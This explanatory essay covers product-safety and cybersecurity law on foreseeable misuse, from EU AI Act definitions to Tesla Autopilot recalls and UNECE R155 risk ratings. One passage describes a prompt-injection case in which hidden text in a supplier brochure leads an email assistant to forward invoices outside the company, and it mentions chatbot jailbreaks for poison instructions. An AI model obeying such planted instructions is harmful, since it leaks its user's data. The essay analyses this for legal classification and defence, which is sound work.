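# Regulations that require AI to resist misuse, and what happens when misuse cannot be prevented

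## How safety rules work and how strict they can be

Product safety law sets out what a manufacturer must do before and after selling something that could injure people. Much of it deals with failures, such as brakes that wear out or insulation that catches fire. Another part deals with people who use a product in ways its maker never intended, as when a thief sends commands to a car over its mobile connection, a patient reprogrammes an insulin pump, or a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Rules for vehicles, medical devices and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now require manufacturers to protect their products against attacks and against misuse they could have foreseen, sometimes in words that sound absolute. How strict such a rule is in practice depends on the procedure around it and on a few words in its text.

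### From a law to a product on sale

Many European Union (EU) product laws follow a common template that dates from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes it as a set of reference provisions that lawmakers apply to each sector-specific law. These provisions include the procedures for checking products and the rules for the bodies that check them.

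The law for a sector lists general "essential requirements". According to the European Commission's official handbook on these laws, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), such requirements set the result to achieve or the hazard to address and leave the technical solution open. For example, a toy for infants must not choke them, but engineers decide how wide its parts should be. The manufacturer first analyses the risks, uses that analysis to determine which requirements apply, and keeps a written record of how the design meets them.

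Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, supply the detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means inspectors must initially assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only to those requirements, and the manufacturer still has to look for risks that the standard doesn't cover. The Commission lets manufacturers choose another technical solution, but they then have to demonstrate from scratch that it meets the law.

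Standards take an average of six years to write, and the European Commission wants to cut this to four, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that work on standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, also ran behind expectations. If standards are not delivered, some laws let the Commission write "common specifications" instead. Ashton reports a political deal of June 2026 that extends this power to more product laws. Under the deal, the Commission may act without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months.

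The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the law. For many products the manufacturer does this alone. For riskier ones the law requires a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the job, often a private testing company. Under some laws a manufacturer who applies the harmonised standards may skip the notified body. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it anywhere in the EU. National authorities spot-check few products afterwards. According to Ashton, they checked 102 per million inhabitants in 2024, which the Commission considers insufficient.

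Cars in the EU are regulated differently, through type approval. The manufacturer submits a vehicle model to a national approval authority, and a testing organisation, called a technical service, examines it on the authority's behalf. The model cannot go on sale until the authority issues a certificate, which is valid in every EU country. The authority also checks that the cars the factory builds still match the approved model. American carmakers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator tests samples later.

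In the United States, a public authority, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices before they can be sold, though it exempts most low-risk devices. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The highest-risk devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker submits evidence, usually from clinical studies, that gives "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

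### Risk and what remains of it

All these routes rely on a vocabulary that is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a company has sold 40,000 front-door locks that open when a camera recognises a resident's face. Early versions opened to anyone who held up a photograph of the resident, so the company added a check that rejects photographs and video. Burglars still open three locks a year by wearing a silicone mask of the resident, and the average loss is €5,000.

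In safety law and engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. For the lock, the chance of a mask burglary is 3 in 40,000 a year, so the risk is 3/40,000 × €5,000, or about 38 cents per lock per year. Engineers often prefer a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, because deaths and injuries are hard to express in euros. The likelihood of a deliberate attack is also less stable than it looks, since one popular video on how to make the mask could multiply it.

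Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has applied its safeguards, here the three mask burglaries. Most safety regimes allow for some residual risk, as long as it is acceptable. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann interprets the AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, not to zero. The Act sets no numerical threshold for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so providers, standards bodies and regulators have to work out what level is acceptable.

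In safety law, "state of the art" usually means what the field generally accepts as good technical practice at a given time, rather than the frontier of research. Suppose a sensor can tell skin from silicone, but only a few suppliers to banks use it, no maker of household locks does, and it would add €60 to the price of a lock. The sensor is technically available but not state of the art for front doors. The Blue Guide ties the assessment to technical know-how when a product goes on the market, so a lock that passes this year may fall short as a new product five years from now, even if the law hasn't changed.

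### Five degrees of strictness

Lawyers in the French tradition distinguish a duty of result from a duty of means, which in English is closer to a duty of care. Someone under a duty of result is in breach whenever the stated outcome does not happen, however hard they tried. For example, a haulier typically must deliver the parcel. Someone under a duty of care is judged on whether they took the measures that others could reasonably expect. A surgeon must provide competent treatment, but a patient's death does not by itself prove a breach.

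Phedon Nicolaides gives a real example of a duty of result in Lexxion's *Judicial Challenges to Recovery of Incompatible State Aid*. Bulgaria had given landowners State aid, meaning public money or advantages that distort competition, by swapping forest land at artificial prices. The European Commission ordered Bulgaria to recover the aid. Bulgaria pointed to its efforts, including tenders for a valuation expert, work on 132 swaps, and recovery orders to the landowners. In November 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that none of this counted as recovery, since the order implied "an obligation to achieve a specific result".

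The Blue Guide says that EU product law sets the results to be achieved and leaves the means to engineers. This does not make every requirement a duty of result, because how strictly a manufacturer is bound to achieve the result depends on the qualifying words in each requirement. Five common forms are described below, roughly from strict to lenient, using the lock as an example of what would count as a breach under each.

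A flat duty of result would read, "The lock shall not open to anyone but a resident." The maker would breach this duty the first time a burglar used a mask to open the lock. Having tested the lock carefully might reduce the maker's fine, but it would not be a defence.

With four more words, the rule would read, "The lock shall keep out non-residents *as far as possible*." A burglary alone would then no longer prove a breach. An inspector would have to identify a measure that the maker could have taken and did not, such as the skin sensor. Read literally, the rule makes no exception for price, so the maker would be in breach. The outcome can therefore depend on whether "possible" means technically possible or possible at a bearable cost. Laws differ on this, and some do not specify which they mean. British safety law has a well-known middle position, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP),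 under which a maker may leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Sensors for all 40,000 locks would cost €2.4 million. If the locks last ten years, mask burglaries at the present rate would cost residents €150,000 over that time, one sixteenth as much. On those figures, ALARP would probably allow the maker to leave out the sensors, even though the literal reading would not.

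"The maker shall take *appropriate* measures against entry by non-residents" is a duty of care. A maker breaches it by leaving out something that a competent maker would have done, given the size of the risk and the state of the art. The lock with no defence against photographs would fail this test anywhere. The lock with no skin sensor probably passes on an ordinary front door, where no competitor fits one either. The same lock might well fail on a pharmacy's drug storeroom, because the stakes are higher and thieves have more reason to use a mask. Because the standard is flexible, a maker may not know whether its measures were appropriate until an inspector or a judge has decided.

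Under "*reasonable assurance* that the lock keeps out non-residents", compliance depends on whether the maker's evidence supports the claim that the lock works. If the maker tested the camera on only twenty colleagues from one office, an authority could refuse approval even though no burglar had ever beaten the lock. A burglary after sound and honest testing is not in itself a breach, although it may lead the authority to look again. This form is hard to place on the scale, because "reasonable assurance" can be harder to satisfy when the maker has to convince a sceptical authority before selling anything than "appropriate" is under self-assessment.

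The most lenient form of rule only requires the maker to run a process: "The maker shall operate a procedure to identify, assess and treat the risk of entry by non-residents." The maker breaches this rule by having no procedure or by not following it. A maker who considered masks, judged the risk tolerable and recorded the reasons has complied, even though a mask still opens its lock. If the maker never considered masks, it may be in breach even if nobody ever uses one.

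Real laws mix these forms. A law can require both a risk-management process and an acceptable level of residual risk, in which case following the process faithfully is not enough. Standards turn a broad legal phrase into steps that an engineer can carry out and an assessor can check. For the AI Act, the JRC expects standards to set requirements for processes and outcomes, with tests to demonstrate that the safeguards work, rather than to prescribe a particular safeguard for every system. The European Commission insists that harmonised standards never replace the law's essential requirements, so a safeguard that meets its standard can still fall short of the law.

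### Duties that nobody can perform

An unconditional duty of result may require something impossible. Roman lawyers held that there is no obligation to do the impossible (*impossibilium nulla obligatio est*), and in 2018 the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that this is a general principle of EU law. The Commission had found that Italy gave unlawful tax relief to bodies that included church institutions, but it did not order Italy to recover the money because Italian land and tax records could not show how much each body owed. A Montessori school that competed with such institutions challenged that decision in court. The judges accepted that an order is invalid if it was impossible to carry out from the day it was adopted. They still annulled the Commission's decision not to order recovery, because the Commission had not properly examined whether Italy could recover at least part of the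 money in some other way.

A government has to establish impossibility "objectively and absolutely", and the Bulgarian case confirmed that merely citing legal, political or practical difficulties is not enough. According to Lexxion, governments in this position always plead impossibility and rarely succeed.

Both cases concern governments and State aid, so applying them to a manufacturer requires inference. One large difference is that a government under a recovery order has to act, while a manufacturer who cannot build a compliant lock can decline to sell one. A flat rule on locks would work as a ban on every lock that fails it, which anyone can obey by not selling those locks. Teichmann draws a similar conclusion from the AI Act, that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if state-of-the-art measures cannot bring its residual risk down to an acceptable level.

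The lock maker would do better to invoke proportionality, the principle that an EU measure must suit its aim and go no further than the aim requires. A rule that took every face-recognition lock off the market because of three burglaries a year would be open to challenge on this ground. The rule might survive, since EU courts allow lawmakers wide discretion and in fields like this strike down only measures that are manifestly inappropriate. When a requirement can be read in two ways, proportionality also gives a court a reason to choose the less burdensome reading.

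### The argument against rules on misuse

One argument against requiring products to resist misuse combines a claim about what the law says, a claim about what technology can do and a claim about how organisations behave. "Prevent" has to mean the same thing throughout, namely that the misuse does not happen. "Box-ticking" means compliance that produces documents without lowering the risk the rule addresses. The argument runs:

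1. The law requires manufacturers to prevent misuse of their products, including deliberate attacks.
2. Preventing misuse is impossible.
3. When the law demands the impossible, the result is box-ticking.

Conclusion: laws that require products to resist misuse produce paperwork and leave the risk where it was.

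## What counts as misuse

The first premise of that argument treats misuse as one thing, but the word covers any use of a product outside its intended purpose, whether by a confused customer, one who knows the use is unintended, a burglar or a controlling boyfriend. Each calls for different safeguards, and a rule can apply to some of these cases and not others.

### Four kinds of misuse

In the face-recognition lock example, suppose a resident lets a plumber in for the afternoon and saves his face under "household" instead of "guests". This is an honest error, since nobody decided that the plumber should have permanent access. The maker can find the problem before the lock goes on sale by watching twenty people set it up, and will hear about it in support calls afterwards. Better design helps a great deal. For example, guest access could be the default and expire after a day.

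People who deliberately use a product outside its intended purpose usually have an understandable reason. A resident may switch off the household lock's check against photographs because it is slow in the dark, or a pharmacist may fit the lock to a drug storeroom. The maker can log the changed setting but not the reason for it, and may never hear about the storeroom. A warning will deter some of these users, but making the check faster would probably work better because residents would no longer have a reason to switch it off.

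In an attack by an outsider, the person who decides to misuse the product has no right to use it at all, like the burglar in the silicone mask. If the mask works, the log records a resident coming home, and the maker learns of the break-in from a police report, if at all. Instructions won't stop someone who wants the lock to fail, so the maker needs technical barriers and has to keep improving them, because burglars will look for a way round each one.

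Harmful use by an authorised user is a separate problem. Suppose a man who shares a flat with his girlfriend reads the log of their face-recognition lock to see when she comes and goes, and one night he deletes her face from the system and locks her out. The lock recognised him correctly, so a better camera would not have prevented this. The maker can see every step he took, but a resident whose ex-partner has moved out would take the same steps. The safeguards that help are limits on what any one resident can do, such as alerting the whole household when somebody opens the log, though these also annoy people who have honest reasons for what they are doing.

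The maker partly controls where use ends and misuse begins, because it states the intended purpose. But the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reproduces, includes what a provider promises in promotional material as well as what it writes in the instructions. A company that advertised its AI lock to pharmacies could hardly claim that using it on a pharmacy storeroom was misuse. Even if the company stated a narrow purpose, it would still have to consider storerooms, because its risk analysis must cover foreseeable misuse.

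### How the definitions differ

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition is partly circular, since it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. It also leaves open whether behaviour counts when the user knows it is wrong.

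In May 2026, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, released a draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, for comment. The draft repeats the EU AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse almost word for word and adds two notes. Under one, foreseeable behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users. Under the other, foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The draft may still change, but if it becomes a harmonised standard, most providers will probably follow it.

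Medical device makers have worked with a similar definition of misuse for years. The International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard known as ISO 14971, defines foreseeable misuse as use the manufacturer did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether by lay people or professionals, on purpose or not. "Readily predictable" sounds narrower than the AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable", because a misuse that a design team would discover only after a week of hard thought might be foreseeable but not readily predictable.

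The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divides the subject differently in its usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1. *Medical devices* (2020) classes mistakes as "use errors", which are part of normal use. It defines "abnormal use" as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of controlling through the user interface. Its examples are sabotage, recklessness and deliberate disregard of safety information. The usability process can identify the risks of abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them. The manufacturer still has to consider safeguards outside the interface.

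Because of the clause about control, whether an act counts as abnormal use depends partly on what the maker could reasonably have done to prevent it. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, says the committees' reason for including the clause "remains a secret". A nurse who mutes an alarm for a whole shift isn't yet engaged in abnormal use if the maker could reasonably have made the mute expire after two minutes. If the mute does expire and the nurse tapes over the loudspeaker, that probably is abnormal use. Medtec China, a trade publication, objects that a deliberate violation within the maker's reasonable control is neither normal nor abnormal use. IEC's notes close part of this gap by counting an intended but mistaken action as a use error, but the nurse who mutes the alarm may not be mistaken about anything. Medtec China also says that the FDA's 2016 guidance is narrower and reserves "abnormal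 use" for abuse and sabotage.

Road vehicles have the most restrictive definition of misuse. ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving, excludes deliberate alterations of the system and use intended to cause harm from its definition (ISO, 2022). It also leaves "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, outside its scope. It does cover a driver who falls asleep while the car steers.

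| | Honest error | Deliberate use outside the purpose | Attack by an outsider | Harmful use by an authorised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | In scope if foreseeable | In scope if foreseeable, on the draft standard's reading | Uncertain; Article 15(5) has a separate rule | In scope if foreseeable, on the draft standard's reading |
| ISO 14971 | In scope if readily predictable | In scope if readily predictable | Security risks are in scope, whether or not they count as misuse | In scope if readily predictable |
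| IEC 62366-1 | Use error | Abnormal use once the interface can do no more | Sabotage is abnormal use | Abnormal use once the interface can do no more |
| ISO 21448 | In scope if foreseeable | Partly in scope; feature abuse is out | Left to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 | Out of scope |

A maker may still have to deal with a kind of misuse where this table shows a gap. For example, ISO 21448 leaves out attacks because another standard covers them, and a car company will normally apply both. Feature abuse is less well covered, and ISO's overview of which standard handles which hazard has no entry for it.

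### What a maker should foresee

None of these definitions specifies whose foresight counts. If the test were what the maker actually foresaw, a careless company would have fewer duties than a careful one. The more sensible test is what a competent maker of that kind of product would have found with reasonable effort, including by reading the complaints it receives. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, in the AI Act's preamble, ties the inquiry to the characteristics and use of the particular system. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants therefore has to know how recruiters behave, including that a busy one will read only the top five names.

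The level of detail matters just as much, because almost any misuse is foreseeable when described vaguely enough and unforeseeable when described precisely enough. Before the first lock went on sale, any engineer could have predicted that somebody would try to fool the camera, but not that they would use a mask cast from one resident's holiday photographs. A useful description is specific enough to help an engineer choose a safeguard but general enough to be predicted. "An object with the shape and colouring of the resident's face" suggests a sensor for skin, while "somebody will try to fool the camera" doesn't suggest any particular safeguard.

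Once an attack is published, at least that attack is foreseeable. It is harder to say whether other attacks of the same class are foreseeable too. A reasonable test is whether a competent engineer who had seen the first attack would expect the second. After photographs opened the early face-recognition locks, the maker should have expected masks, since a mask is the obvious next step and needs no new discovery. The photographs gave the maker no reason to expect a burglar to send false commands to the lock's motor by radio, although that also gets past the lock.

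On a strict reading, foreseeable misuse includes anything people are known to do, whatever their motives, and obvious variations on it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, came close to this position in a September 2026 letter about Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He wrote that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, must ensure "adequate safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuse", and asked whether the agency had tested those safeguards with the cabin camera covered, or with drivers using hats and sunglasses to interfere with the camera. Some legal scholars would add that a company should work harder to prevent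 misuse when the possible harm is greater, so the maker of a system capable of causing a catastrophe could hardly ever claim that it could not have foreseen a misuse.

The lenient reading limits the duty to what ordinary users readily do with the particular product. Legal scholars who apply the economics of accident law to the AI Act would let a provider stop searching for new misuses once further search costs more than the harm it is expected to uncover. Recital 65 partly supports this view. Like ISO 14971, it uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". It also encourages specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse but states that such training should not be required, which is a large concession for a system that gets most of its behaviour from training.

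The lenient reading is weak on motive, because ISO 14971 and the European draft both explicitly include intentional misuse and the recital doesn't contradict them. It is stronger on effort, because "reasonably" has to limit something. Under the strict reading, foreseeing a class of misuse need not mean having to stop every instance of it. That duty would be unworkable for chatbot companies, which can all foresee that users will look for wordings that get round a refusal, because the possible wordings are endless. Foreseeability only determines what goes into the risk analysis, and the rest of the rule determines how much the maker must then do. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk under conditions of foreseeable misuse, and leaves the level to them. A provider could therefore foresee a class of misuse, fail to stop some of it and still comply.

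### Drivers who defeat the attention check

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Older Teslas measured the pressure of hands on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was attentive. Drivers found they could wedge an orange or a ball into the wheel instead, according to InsideEVs, and Tesla dealt with the trick in later models.

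After a Model S hit a lorry in May 2016, NHTSA investigated Autopilot and closed the case without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had added a "strike out" rule, under which a driver who ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. In a second investigation, reported in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA examined 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the other 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to react. In 145 it left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role.

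These crashes involve different kinds of misuse. Switching off the steering by accident is an honest error. Using Autopilot on a slippery road against Tesla's recommendations could be ignorance or choice, and so could looking away from the road. NHTSA found that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving that it encouraged drivers to trust it, while its checks on them were weak. It concluded that this mismatch led to misuse and avoidable crashes, a finding that did not depend on the drivers' motives.

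In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, reporting that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and to reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA's reasoning was closer to a duty of care than a duty of result, although the recall's official subject, "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", sounds like the latter. The agency compared Tesla's controls with those of other carmakers and considered whether they were appropriate and sufficient for this design and for what drivers expected of it, so one sleeping driver would not have proved a defect.

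In April 2024, on the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same types in updated cars and mentions concerns from the agency's own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Because NHTSA gave no mileage for comparison, the 20 crashes do not show whether such crashes had become rarer. By January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts completed repairs, so it is not evidence that drivers pay more attention.

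Under ISO 21448, the sleeping driver is a case of "indirect misuse", because he does not cause the car's mistake but removes the person who was supposed to catch it. The standard describes this type of accident as a combination of events in which the car steers wrongly, the driver fails to notice, and the camera fails to detect his inattention. Suppose the car steers wrongly once in 10,000 hours, drivers are inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and the camera misses one inattentive driver in ten. If these events are independent, all three coincide once in 2 million hours. If a driver blinds the camera in order to sleep, the last two are certain, and all three coincide once in 10,000 hours, which is 200 times as often. A risk estimate that assumes honest error can therefore be far too low when misuse is deliberate.

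ISO 21448 would probably treat the orange in the steering wheel as feature abuse and exclude it. The boundary is harder to draw for sunglasses. Any carmaker would expect drivers to wear them against the sun, while wearing them to hide closed eyes is abuse, yet the camera may receive the same picture in both cases. A carmaker that wants the camera to work for drivers who wear sunglasses against the sun therefore has to solve most of the problem of detecting drivers who use them to hide closed eyes.

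### Pumps, scans, hidden instructions and jailbreaks

Some people with diabetes have connected older insulin pumps to homemade software that adjusts the dose automatically, often through a radio link that the maker had poorly protected. These patients are authorised users who deliberately depart from the pump's intended purpose, hoping for better treatment. Once instructions circulate online, the behaviour is readily predictable, so it falls under ISO 14971. Under IEC 62366-1 it is probably abnormal use, because no message on the pump's screen will stop someone who controls the pump from a phone. The maker must still consider other safeguards, such as a maximum dose that no outside command can exceed. Closing the radio link would keep out attackers but also end a treatment that patients value.

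Responsibility for a device can also shift to someone who modifies it. Under ISO 14971, a person who modifies a device and makes it available under their own name should count as the manufacturer of the modified device. This description covers someone who sells altered pumps under their own brand, but not a patient who alters only their own pump.

A clinician may have good reasons to use a tool on patients it was not meant for. For example, a doctor might run software designed to find fractures in adults' X-rays on a nine-year-old at night, because no radiologist is on duty until morning. ISO 14971 lists the patient population as a typical element of intended use, so this is misuse even if the doctor follows every operating step correctly. The standard does not cover the doctor's decision to use the device in a particular procedure. Agarwal's *Begin Your Risk Analysis with Intended Use and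 Foreseeable Misuse* classifies such off-label use as abnormal use. The case fits IEC's definition of abnormal use less easily, because the software could read the child's age from the image file and display a warning, which is a reasonable control through the interface. Refusing to analyse the image would prevent the misuse, but it would also overrule a doctor who may know that an unreliable second opinion is better than none.

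With AI assistants, the person who causes the misuse may never touch the product. Suppose an assistant can read and send a company's email, and an employee asks it to summarise a supplier's brochure. The brochure contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The employee used the product as intended. This is an attack by an outsider, and the AI Act's separate rule on "unauthorised third parties" fits it more naturally than the definition of misuse. The definition may also cover it, through foreseeable human behaviour or "interaction with other systems", though it is doubtful that a brochure counts as a system. If another company's AI agent had sent the instruction by mistake, "interaction with other systems" would fit well and there would be no attacker. In either case, the provider may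 see only an ordinary email leaving the account. The provider could require the employee's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address, which would help wherever the instruction came from.

A paying user who jailbreaks a chatbot is authorised to use the system but not to bypass its refusals. If he wants instructions for making a poison to kill someone, this is harmful use by an authorised user who attacks the safeguards. His intent to harm would take the case outside foreseeable misuse under a definition like that of ISO 21448, but not under the European draft's reading of Article 3(13). Other users may type the same words out of curiosity or to test the product for a newspaper. The provider sees the same text from all of them, so a definition that depends on motive would be hard to apply during the conversation, even if software could sometimes infer intent. Checking a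 password does not help, because the user is who he claims to be, but the provider can limit what the model will explain to anyone, look for patterns across an account's conversations and close accounts that keep trying.

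## What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

The main international rule against hacking cars gives some support to the first premise, that the law requires manufacturers to prevent misuse. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, requires carmakers to implement measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks", in a clause with no qualifier such as "appropriate" or "as far as possible". The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments from Europe, Asia and elsewhere agree on common vehicle rules. R155 applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as the brakes. In the EU, new models have had to comply since July 2022 and most models with an existing approval since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide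 from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency.

### The certificate and the risk assessment

A carmaker must hold a certificate for its cyber security management system before it can get approval for a car. This system consists of the responsibilities and procedures the company uses to find and treat the risk of attack. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

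Under paragraph 7.2, this system must include procedures for identifying and treating risks, testing vehicles, keeping the risk assessment current and detecting new attacks on cars already on the road. The company must maintain the system after production stops, until no vehicle of that type is still running, which could take thirty years for a popular hatchback. In May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what legal basis such duties have once production ends, and what happens to safety when a manufacturer closes down, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

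Most of this is a duty to run a process, the most lenient form on the scale. A stricter part requires the procedures to ensure that the company mitigates, "within a reasonable timeframe", threats that need a response. A company that followed a flawless procedure but took two years to block a remote attack on the brakes would probably be in breach.

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each model. The maker must examine the car's critical parts, how they interact with each other and with outside systems, every threat in the first part of the regulation's Annex 5, and "any other relevant risk". That part has 67 numbered entries, including a dishonest employee with access to the maker's servers and a virus on a USB stick.

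Taken literally, the "exhaustive" requirement is impossible to meet, because nobody can list attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For the threats listed in Annex 5, though, the duty is easy to perform and check, and the authority must refuse approval if the maker skipped one. For other threats, the word "relevant" leaves room for judgement about what a competent maker would have found, which makes it a duty of care. This difference gives makers a reason to concentrate on the list. Regulators recognised this danger at a 2022 workshop, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), where they concluded that R155 worked mainly through the risk assessment and might become less effective if Annex 5 became the checklist.

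### Protection in proportion to the risk

Paragraph 7.3.4 requires the maker to protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified. On balance, this is a duty of care rather than a duty of result. The next sentence of the paragraph requires "proportionate mitigations", and UNECE defines a mitigation as a measure that reduces risk, which need not mean removing it. The definition of risk assessment also includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable or tolerable, which would be pointless if the law tolerated none. However, the grounds for refusing approval list failure to protect the vehicle and lack of proportionate mitigations as alternatives, which suggests that a maker could have the mitigations and still be refused.

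R155 is less clear about how much the maker must spend, since it sets no acceptable level of risk and no test for weighing costs. Zenzic's *Cyber Legal Report* (2022) notes that the British "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test is not a stated requirement for vehicle cybersecurity approval.

The duty also covers only the risks identified in the manufacturer's own assessment. A manufacturer that overlooks a risk does not breach paragraph 7.3.4 by leaving it untreated, so the authority would have to show that the assessment was inadequate.

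The maker has less freedom where Annex 5 pairs a threat with a mitigation. It must use every listed mitigation that is relevant to a risk it has found. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, it must use another appropriate one. But the list is worded loosely, so the maker still has much of that freedom. For example, it must protect against attacks through a USB port by applying "security controls" to external interfaces, but the annex does not specify which controls. Measures to detect malicious messages inside the car only "should be considered".

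### Mitigations that are not feasible

R155 lets makers replace a mitigation they cannot build, but only in older models. If a listed mitigation is "technically not feasible", the maker must still treat the risk with another appropriate mitigation and give the authority its assessment of the problem. The provision covers approvals first issued before 1 July 2024 for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers, and before 1 July 2029 for motorcycles and other light vehicles. It also covers extensions of those approvals, so a car approved in 2023 could still qualify after a facelift in 2028 if the authority treats the facelift as an extension.

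The same dates appear in paragraph 7.3.1, which makes allowance for vehicles that could not be developed under the new management system. This suggests the drafters were thinking of old designs. A car designed in 2017 may have a control unit too slow to check digital signatures, and replacing it could mean redesigning much of the electronics. The maker of a new car can choose a faster unit from the start.

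A new vehicle model may still need a mitigation that nobody can yet supply. Annex 5 requires vehicles to verify that the messages they receive are authentic, and it gives satellite navigation signals as one example of messages an attacker could fake. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) reports that an expert from SAE International, an engineers' association, objected at a UN meeting in January 2023 that carmakers had not yet broadly deployed cryptographic authentication of these signals. The British expert replied that R155 did not mandate any technology. The SAE expert agreed, but said the example had already become a requirement in practice for one supplier. Governments revised the explanations of faked messages later that year, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but the current annex still mentions satellite navigation.

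The maker of a new car could verify the car's position by other means, such as comparing the satellite signal with the wheel speeds and motion sensors. Annex 5 itself suggests comparing data sources to counter some attacks on sensors. The maker could also argue that a mitigation nobody can build is "not sufficient", which would allow a substitute whatever the date of the approval. This argument would make the special provision for older models unnecessary, which counts against it. In its favour, that provision opens with "in particular", which suggests it applies a general rule to older models, and an authority that rejected both solutions might have to refuse every new car with satellite navigation. As a last resort, the maker can redesign the car so that nothing important depends on the satellite position, or leave the feature out. Makers have gone further with some older models and stopped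 selling them.

### A forged software update

R155 does not prescribe a method for rating risks, but the Vehicle Certification Agency notes that the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. Under that standard, engineers identify what an attacker could damage and how serious the damage would be. They trace the possible ways of attacking it, rate how feasible each one is, and combine seriousness and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. One way to rate feasibility is to score the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires, with more points for a harder attack.

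Suppose a maker sends updates for its brake controller over the mobile network. Annex 5 lists fabricating such an update as threat 12.1. In the first design, the car accepts any file in the right format, and an expert with specialised radio equipment could forge one within a week. A forged update could disable the brakes at speed, so the team rates the impact as severe, the highest level. In the illustrative ratings below, an attack's feasibility is high if its total is under 14 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. With a severe impact, those levels give risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2.

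| | Unsigned update over the air | Stolen signing key | Debug mode through the diagnostic socket | Debug mode once a cheap tool is on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 52 | 21 | 4 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | Low | High |
| Risk value | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

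Annex 5 requires "secure software update procedures" against threat 12.1 and leaves the details to the engineers. The team decides that the company will sign each update with a secret digital key. The car rejects any file without a valid signature. It also rejects genuine files older than the version it is running, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. A forger would now have to steal the key, which the company keeps in a dedicated security module. This lowers the risk from that attack path from 5 to 2.

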